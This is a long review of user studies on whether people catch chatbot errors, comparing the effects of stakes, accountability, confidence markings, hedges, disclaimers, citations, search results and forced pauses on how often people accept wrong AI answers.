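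A serious subject can make people warier without helping them judge whether an answer is right. Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. People rated the medical answers as less accurate but showed no sign of being better at telling right ones from wrong ones, even though the wrong dose was several times too high. However, they were judging someone else's conversation and had nothing at stake.

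Bonuses can also reward the wrong behaviour. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify distorted pictures with help from an image classifier, and paid some of them a bonus for choosing to solve a picture themselves and getting it right. When every picture carried this bonus, people accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the picture themselves 13% of the time, against 50% in the group without bonuses. But acceptance also fell on pictures where the AI was better than people, from 73% to 30%, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. Some participants chose to solve the picture themselves but entered the AI's answer and collected the bonus.

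A bonus limited to pictures on which the AI had low confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 50% to 57% on the pictures where people outperformed the AI. But this bonus rewarded people for working alone, whereas the traveller would have gained from a correct answer however she reached it.

Pension decisions involve much larger sums. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then showed each person a portfolio that GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o had recommended in 2024. After seeing it, 81% changed their choices. Those who did typically moved only about halfway towards the advice, though they had already chosen portfolios of their own. The task had no single right answer and the study had no low-stakes group, so it can't show whether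 higher stakes help people catch errors.

### Having to justify a decision

Accountability, such as having to explain a decision to a supervisor, is a different kind of stake. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested its effect with a simulated flight task. Holding people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions led them to miss fewer problems that the automated aid had failed to announce and to follow fewer of its wrong instructions.

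A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in a combat simulation. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but not among students who were accountable for their performance.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable and found no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel responsible.

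Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not reduce automation bias. People can ignore a reminder without consequence, whereas someone who expects to be questioned may want a reason ready. Yet some lawyers still cite invented cases, even though they can expect questions from a judge.

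### What a decisive test would need

The third view better fits the direction of the effect. Money reduced reliance on bad advice in both the film experiments and the mazes, and people given rewards and feedback on reasoning problems rejected more wrong answers. Johnson's result is the main exception. The second view better fits the size of the effect, because people with AI did much worse than people without it even when they had money at stake. But the film experiments can't show whether people failed to think or misplaced their trust in the model, so they support the second view only moderately.

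To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need stakes high enough to make checking clearly worthwhile. In the earlier example, an error had to waste about 28 minutes to make a two-minute check worthwhile. At 20 cents a minute, that is about $5.60, or 28 times the 20 cents at stake on each film question. Paying thousands of people on that scale would be expensive.

A cheaper way is to make checking easier. If a reliable page is one click away and takes ten seconds to read, that threshold falls to about 46 cents. Researchers could then tell everyone how often the chatbot is wrong and compare stakes of 10 cents and $2 per question. If the third view is right, many more people would open the page for $2. If people rarely opened it even for $2, despite knowing the error rate, that would be considerable evidence for the second view.

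The researchers would also have to record who opened the page. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tracked checking in this way and found that people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check answers elsewhere. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A test that measured only accuracy couldn't show whether people were checking more often or checking better.

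If each person saw ten answers and one of them was wrong, the test would need nearly 400 people per group to detect a fall in the miss rate from 60% to 50%. The test could also compare accountability with money by having some groups explain their answers to an expert afterwards.

Even $2 is a small loss compared with a missed flight or a wrong dose. Researchers can't let people act on planted medical errors, but they could study people who use a chatbot to fill in their own tax forms. They could record which answers participants check, then correct any mistakes before participants file the forms.

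## Do confidence markings, hedges and disclaimers help?

Even someone with a lot to lose can't check every answer, so it would help to know which ones are doubtful. The traveller's chatbot could have printed "three months" in red, begun its reply with "I'm not sure, but", or shown a notice below the chat that it can make mistakes. The red print would mark one figure as doubtful, the hedge would mark one answer, and the notice would apply to everything the chatbot writes.

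All three views give some reason to expect these cues to work. A hedge removes the confident tone that, on the first view, causes the problem. On the second view, a sign of doubt might make people think again about a question they had stopped considering once they had a ready-made answer. On the third view, people need to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, and a good cue would provide that information.

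### Colouring the doubtful figures

In a second SUV experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested coloured numbers on 120 online workers. Everyone made three comparisons between cars using an AI search tool, this time built on GPT-3. The last comparison again involved the Toyota 4Runner, and the tool's first answer was likely to contain a wrong number.

The colours came from the model's probabilities. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tool could show a number in the model's answer in green if its probability was above 50%, and in red otherwise. One group saw both colours, another saw only red, and a control group saw plain text.

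On the last task, 26% of the control group chose the right car, compared with 58% of people who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two colour schemes could easily be due to chance.

The colours helped mainly by leading people to ask again, especially when the first answer was likely to be wrong. Many participants began by asking the tool for the whole comparison. Among those with colours, five of 24 followed up on the second task, where the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the last task, where it was usually wrong. Of the 19 people in the control group who began the same way, only two followed up, and all 19 got the last task wrong.

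However, the study's design made both the colours and the follow-up questions unusually reliable. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last task. Correct figures therefore tended to be green, and anyone who asked again on the last task got the correct figures. A real tool might repeat its mistake, and the user would probably take that as confirmation. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

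### When the marks point to the wrong place

A low-probability token isn't always a likely error. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 30 programmers and Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three flawed programs. One program had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probability, one had no highlights, and one had highlights on what a programmer was most likely to change, based on how nine other programmers had corrected the same code.

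The programmers took 8.6 minutes on average with highlights based on likely changes, 9.6 minutes with highlights based on probability, and 9.3 minutes with none. Their programs passed 50% of the tests with the first kind of highlight, 30% with the second, and 38% with none, though these differences in test results could be due to chance.

One example shows why probability was a poor guide to errors. The code contained a 1 that should have been −1, but the probability highlights drew attention to the name of a function. Programmers can name a function in many ways, so any particular name has a low probability even if it isn't wrong. A car's cargo space has only one right value, which may be why probabilities worked better for the SUVs. The better highlights are hard to reproduce because a tool would have to predict corrections that nobody has made yet.

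Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more realistic confidence markings. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Others saw a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading behind each word, darker for less probable words. Everyone could open links or search Google before deciding.

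| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 51.7% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| One score per answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 0.60 |
| A score per step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 0.87 |
| Shading behind words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 1.02 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and the differences in d' could be due to chance. The shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, possibly because words with little or no shading looked safe.

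People who saw a score for each step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. They may have felt that studying the scores was a way of checking the answer, although the same model produced both.

These results look much worse than the SUV results, probably partly because of the quality of the marks. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's uncertainty without adjusting it, and models often express high confidence in wrong answers. The medical questions were also hard to look up. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

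### "I'm not sure, but"

Hedges have the advantage that people already understand them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". The effect of phrases in between can be harder to predict. People relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time but on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, so a speaker who mentions being sure may raise doubts that a plain answer would not.

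In September 2023, researchers tested whether hedges help people catch errors. They gave 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to half the answers, chosen at random. One group saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

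| Group and answers | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| Personal hedges: hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| Personal hedges: other answers | 56.4% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
| Impersonal hedges: hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |
| Impersonal hedges: other answers | 67.2% | 5.2% | 1.18 |

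Personal hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the hedges were placed at random and so carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably worked by prompting people to look elsewhere. People in the group with personal hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse right and wrong answers separately, so these findings are less certain than the overall result that personal hedges raised accuracy from 64% to 73%.

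People who had no AI got 74% right, so the hedges only offset the harm the AI had done. But half of this AI's answers were wrong, so it had little chance of being useful. If it had usually been right, needless doubt would have done more harm.

Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among those who saw no hedges. If the same is true of commercial chatbots, a company that adds honest hedges could lose users to competitors that don't.

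Milder hedges may go unnoticed. In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron (*But it sounded confident*, 2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Europe, 15 short exchanges about health problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. An AI tool had written the replies in either a confident or a tentative tone, and five contained advice the researchers considered wrong. One tentative reply told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that "it's probably just eye strain or dehydration".

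The chatbot's tone made almost no difference to how confident it sounded. Rated for confidence on a seven-point scale, accurate replies averaged 5.4 when the tone was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative, while inaccurate replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1. The ratings varied much more with the accuracy of the advice than with its tone, perhaps because sensible advice sounds more assured.

This is weaker evidence against hedges than it appears. "Probably" signals doubt much less clearly than "I'm not sure", and nobody had tested whether readers would recognize the tentative replies as tentative. The replies also differed in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tone. Participants said what they would do about someone else's symptoms, and on average 23% of them judged each piece of wrong advice accurate.

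### Notices that apply to every answer

Seven of the replies in that survey came with a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice doesn't replace a doctor's opinion. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for replies without one. Denecke and Gabarron say the effect is modest and depends on the situation. The disclaimers varied in wording and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so the survey can't show how much any disclaimer changed people's intentions.

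In an experiment in Germany in October 2023, researchers showed 508 adults a conversation in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, explained whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Half the participants first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

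Many participants may not have taken in the notice. More than half failed a question about what they had been told about the chatbot's data, but excluding those who failed didn't change the result. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the notice was.

The sunscreen information was also correct. If the notice had made readers doubt it, they would have been worse off, even though the researchers would have recorded an effect.

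A notice that appears with every answer doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. It can still help if it makes people read more carefully, as the warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues seemed to do. But people see the same notices on commercial chatbots every day and can easily stop reading them.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Coloured figures and hedges can point to particular errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often an answer is right, doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

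Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia. For each question, they calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities. They showed people the model's answer with its usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got between 37% and 50% of them wrong.

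Given one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the answers had more confidence in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. Most of the useful information about errors in the models' probabilities was missing from the text that people read.

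In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Hedges lowered people's confidence in the answer, as intended. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This supports the first view, since people found an answer more believable when it came with more text, whether or not the text gave them a good reason to believe it.

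The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model hedged only when its own confidence was low, by keeping only the ratings in which the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who doubts answer A still may not know whether to choose B, C or D. In the SUV experiment, people could act on their doubts by asking again, and the tool then gave them the right figures.

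### How often current models guess

A model can also answer "I don't know", which gives the user no wrong answer to accept. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

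In late October 2026, this rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Leading models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess.

News reports can oversimplify the figures. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Argon's rate was lower. A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. In Artificial Analysis's September figures, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

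The hallucination rate also differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 40, so 20 of its 80 answers (25%) are wrong. Another model answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest, so five of its 55 answers (9%) are wrong. The second model's users see far fewer errors, but they get no answer to 45 questions, compared with 20 for the first model's users. Both models would make fewer errors on easier questions.

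### How useful would a fairly good marker be?

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a marker flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Only 44% of the 160 flags are on wrong answers, and the remaining 30 errors look safe because they have no flag.

The marker is still valuable to someone who uses it to decide what to check. If a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

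| Answers checked | Number of answers | Errors among them | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 25 |
| Flagged only | 160 | 70 | 56 | 5.7 |
| Unflagged only | 840 | 30 | 24 | 70 |

With the flags, finding each error takes less than a quarter as much effort. On the third view, people should therefore check more of the flagged answers and fewer of the others, which is sensible as long as they do check the flagged ones.

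The danger is that people check unflagged answers less without acting on the flags. A careful user might catch 40 of the 100 errors without a marker. If she stops checking unflagged answers once she has one, she must check at least 71% of the flagged answers to catch 40 errors again. In the SUV experiment, only about half the people who saw colours followed up on the last task. The people who saw colours still did better than the control group, because hardly anyone in the control group was checking.

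A marker's flags also become less reliable as the chatbot improves. If only ten of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same marker flags seven wrong answers and 99 right ones, so about 14 of every 15 flags are false alarms. People who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the flags. Developers could make the marker flag fewer right answers, but it would then usually miss more wrong ones.

An unflagged answer can still be worth checking when an error would have serious consequences. With the original marker, about 3.6% of unflagged answers are wrong. Even if "three months" had appeared without a flag, a two-minute check would have saved the traveller about 14 minutes on average, because she stood to lose eight hours if the answer was wrong.

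## Do sources and fact-checking tools help?

The traveller could have checked the passport rule in seconds if the chatbot had put a link to the embassy's page beside its answer. She would still have had to open the link, find the rule, and notice that it was six months rather than three. A link can also do harm if she trusts the answer more just because it is there.

### How often people open sources

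In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 online workers each ask GPT-4 ten questions on any subject (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some participants saw answers without citations, while others saw one or five numbered citations after each answer and could hover over a number to see a web address. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

People hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Even this overstates how often they checked sources, because someone who reads a web address hasn't seen the page. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations looked at one at least once.

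Participants trusted answers more when they came with citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. For some participants, the researchers replaced the cited links with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might have cited a page about taxes. These random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The increase disappeared when people checked the random citations. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

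This fits the first view if citations count as part of an answer's style, since they can persuade people who never read them. Someone who holds the third view could reply that writers who give sources tend to be more careful, so trusting such writers is a sensible habit. Ding and colleagues didn't check whether GPT-4's answers were right, so we can't tell from their experiment whether citations made people accept more errors.

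AI summaries seem to reduce visits to web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which Google's summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased the number of searches that ended without any click by a third.

People check much more when an experiment encourages them to. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers, all from the 2025 model GPT-4.1, were wrong. The answers included links, and a button below them opened a Google search for the question. People could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

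Eighty-seven percent of participants checked at least once, but this includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. Twenty-eight percent never opened another page. The chatbot's own links made up about 1% of the pages people visited, not counting other AI tools.

Whether people checked an answer seemed to depend more on habit than on the answer itself. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. Only 54 opened them for some questions but not others, although 115 said afterwards that they checked in certain circumstances. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

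This fits poorly with the third view, which predicts that people will save their effort for doubtful answers. People opened web pages only somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

General trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust (more trusting than about five people in six) had about a fifteenth of the average person's odds of opening an ordinary web page. The researchers describe this as prior trust, but they measured it after the questions. People who had looked elsewhere and caught the chatbot's mistakes may have reported less trust as a result.

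The experiment probably overstates how much people check in daily life. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the pages they visited.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI summaries that appeared. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with all the pages its summary cited. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

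| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages support it, at least in general terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only flies around it) |
| Cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |

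Eleven percent of the claims lacked proper support. Since the average summary contained about 13 claims, 58% of summaries had at least one such claim.

The true figure is probably lower because the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which many summaries cited. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share without support would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also counted as unsupported because the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it.

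An unsupported claim may still be true, and the page cited for a supported claim may be wrong. The 11% therefore measures something different from the 9% of wrong answers in the SimpleQA test of Google's summaries.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports much worse results for medical questions. In 3,474 of Google's summaries, an automated judge was able to assess 12,175 cited statements and found that the cited text supported only 47.1% of them. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the health claims in their sample.

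Much of this gap may come from differences in method. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, even in vaguer terms, whereas the medical study checked each statement against the text cited for it. The two studies also used different questions and different automated judges, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for medical summaries in general.

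The stricter test is closer to a reader's experience, because she would probably open the link beside a sentence rather than every page in the list. The typical summary collected by Xu and colleagues cited eight pages. The most common fault, a claim that none of the cited pages supports, also took the most work to find. A reader could discover the mistake about Artemis II from one page, but she would have to read them all to establish that none mentions AXS.

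### People still accepted errors when they could search

Tools for checking answers still left people well short of the accuracy they could have reached. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, everyone could search the web, but people's odds of choosing the right answer were still nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

The researchers also tested whether a warm manner made a difference. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The researchers' statistical model implies roughly these rates for a typical participant:

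| Chatbot's style | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Warm | 53% | 15% | 1.0 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasize that a chatbot's warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, because only that effect was statistically significant. But the effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them, without much changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

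People checked about equally often with both chatbots, so the warm one didn't persuade them by discouraging checks. The researchers suggest that its tone swayed people when sources disagreed. That supports the first view, though only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them considered it a reason not to.

Warmth had no significant effect on how often people found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had two other wrong options, and some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's mistake may have chosen one of those.

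People who opened more web pages were no more accurate, but these questions were unusually hard to look up. The researchers had chosen most of them because sources conflicted or the wording contained an easily overlooked detail. They also took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia, but the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela. Anyone who checked Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries would have found Venezuela ahead of Colombia, which would have seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer.

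The number of pages someone opens is also a poor measure of how well they check, because a person who finds the embassy's page at once may open fewer pages than a person who struggles to find it.

The researchers suggest using other AI tools as another way to check answers, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Participants who used other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual. Use of these tools was linked to accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. The other tools may mainly have confirmed right answers, or the people who chose to use them may have been better at finding information.

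People who said they knew more about a question's topic accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers. They may have overestimated their knowledge, or the wrong answer may have matched something they half remembered. For example, the chatbot answered "mosquitoes" to a question about the deadliest single man-eater, which was a tigress. People may have accepted this because they remembered that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal.

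### Does clicking a button make people sceptical?

Liao and Sundar varied how people could check the answers. According to McVerry, they told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The chatbot was either more or less conversational.

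The participants also had different ways to verify the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Some had to click a button to check the evidence before they could continue, while others could ignore the button. The rest had no way to verify the answer.

The warning icon alone wasn't enough to offset the extra trust people placed in the more conversational chatbot. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of participants did it.

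Clicking the button may have made people sceptical, but people who already doubted that ginger beats chemotherapy also had more reason to click. Suppose half the participants distrust the chatbot and rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, while the other half rate it at 5. If only the doubters click, the average rating will be 3 among those who click and 5 among the rest, even if clicking changes nobody's mind.

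Ding and colleagues similarly found that people had less trust in answers whose citations they had checked. They argued that low trust led people to check, not the reverse.

The compulsory button helps to separate these explanations because both believers and doubters had to click it. If checking itself makes people sceptical, that group as a whole should trust the chatbot less than the group that could not check. McVerry reports that users who could verify the information were more sceptical, which is encouraging, but gives no figures for this comparison.

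All the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons would also have made people doubt true ones. It also can't show how much a faulty checking tool would help. A tool that found support for the claim about ginger might have left people more convinced of it.

### Search results shown beside the answer

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 560 American participants to see search results or not, so the comparison didn't depend on who chose to check. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate the accuracy of nine answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in August 2024. Three answers were accurate, three were slightly false and three were very false.

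One question was about swallowing gum. In the accurate answer, the gum passes through the body. The slightly false answer added that gum can often block the intestines and require medical attention. In the very false answer, the gum wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third group had to run a Google search themselves and upload a screenshot of it.

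| What people had | Accurate answers | Slightly false answers | Very false answers | Gap between accurate and slightly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Three search results beside it | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of accurate and slightly false answers. They didn't lower the ratings of accurate answers, so people weren't just becoming more suspicious. This is good evidence that checking other sources improves judgment, no matter who checks them.

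Only people who searched for themselves gave accurate answers higher ratings. Their search results were no more relevant or correct than those the second group saw. The researchers suggest that people may be wary of evidence that an AI seems to supply to support its own answer. That caution would be reasonable, but it seems at odds with the finding that even random citations raised trust.

The improvement was still modest. The search results included a correct answer about nine times out of ten, yet people rated slightly false answers at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Some may not have read the results closely, and others may have thought an answer with one false detail was mostly accurate. The experiment used ratings, so it can't show how many people would have acted on the false advice.

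Search probably helped here because the questions were easier to check than those in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where it hadn't helped. Many dealt with popular misconceptions, which plenty of websites correct. Everyone in the two search groups also got results for every answer, including people who wouldn't normally have checked. Searching can make a falsehood more believable when the available pages repeat it, as Aslett and colleagues found with false news.

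These results fit both the second and third views. Search results give people something to compare with the ready-made answer, and having them on the same screen makes checking easier. But a company might not profit from offering them, since people who saw or ran searches rated the language model at about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.6 for people who saw only its answers.

### When a link helps and when it only reassures

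What a reader learns from opening a link depends on the page as well as the answer:

| Chatbot's answer | Linked page | What happens if the traveller reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (right) | The embassy's current rule | She confirms the right answer |
| Six months (right) | An old blog that gives three months | She may reject the right answer |
| Three months (wrong) | The embassy's current rule | She can catch the error |
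| Three months (wrong) | An old blog that gives three months | She becomes surer of the wrong answer |

A link to a source can expose an error only if the user opens it and checks the answer against the source. Even if the user never opens it, the link may make the answer look better researched.

Links could increase the number of errors people accept, even if every link leads to a good page. Suppose a user sees 100 wrong answers without links and accepts 60 of them. With links, she opens the sources for 10 answers and catches 8 of those errors, but the links make her accept 70% of the other 90. She now accepts 65 wrong answers instead of 60.

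She would have to open the sources for 20 of the 100 answers to do as well as she did without links. If reading the sources exposed only 40% of the errors instead of 80%, she would have to open them for all 100. These numbers are invented, and no experiment here measured how much citations raise the miss rate. But people looked at citations for only about a tenth of the answers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, so even a small increase in trust could outweigh the benefit of the checks.

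Better links would make checking more worthwhile. With the same 9% error rate and 80% catch rate as before, spending half a minute on each of eight cited pages is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 56 minutes of the traveller's time. If a link led straight to the relevant sentence on an official page, the check would take ten seconds and that threshold would fall to 2.3 minutes.

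However, a quick link is of little use if it leads to the page the mistake came from. If the chatbot took "three months" from the old blog, its link would probably lead there too. The traveller would then be more likely to catch the error if she ignored the link and went to the embassy's website herself.

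## Do second opinions and forced pauses help?

The traveller could also have asked a second chatbot, or written down her own guess about the passport rule before asking the first. The second view holds that a finished answer stops people thinking. If that is right, both steps should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious of every answer.

### Deciding first, or waiting for the answer

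Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to make themselves think before they act. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained why, but it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

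In an experiment on choosing meal ingredients with AI help, some people saw the AI's suggestion at once, while others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The slowed-down groups accepted 48% of the AI's wrong choices, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The three methods worked about equally well. But even the slowed-down groups found the right ingredient in only 27% of the meals the AI got wrong, while people without AI found it in 49%.

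Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% with a forced pause and 56% without), so the pauses must have led people to reject more of the AI's right answers. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which could be due to chance. Even if the fall was real, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because d', which measures that ability, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. But a real chatbot is usually wrong less often than this AI was. Among 100 answers with nine errors, the same changes would mean accepting one or two fewer wrong answers and rejecting four or five more right ones.

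In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 of their American participants answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test before seeing advice from GPT-4o. Participants could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second saw it with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with red highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without naming it, so they had to work out which answer the reasons supported.

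These are the results when the advice differed from a person's first answer:

| Form of the advice | Wrong advice accepted (miss rate) | Right advice rejected (false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% | 0.53 |

The first row is evidence against a simple version of the second view. These people worked out their own answers first but still abandoned them for wrong advice more than half the time. However, they had reason to doubt themselves, since only 36% of their first answers were right.

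Highlighting lowered the miss rate by 18 percentage points but raised the false alarm rate by 14, so it mostly made participants more suspicious. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. Participants weren't supposed to use outside sources, so the reminder may have worked by making them reread the question.

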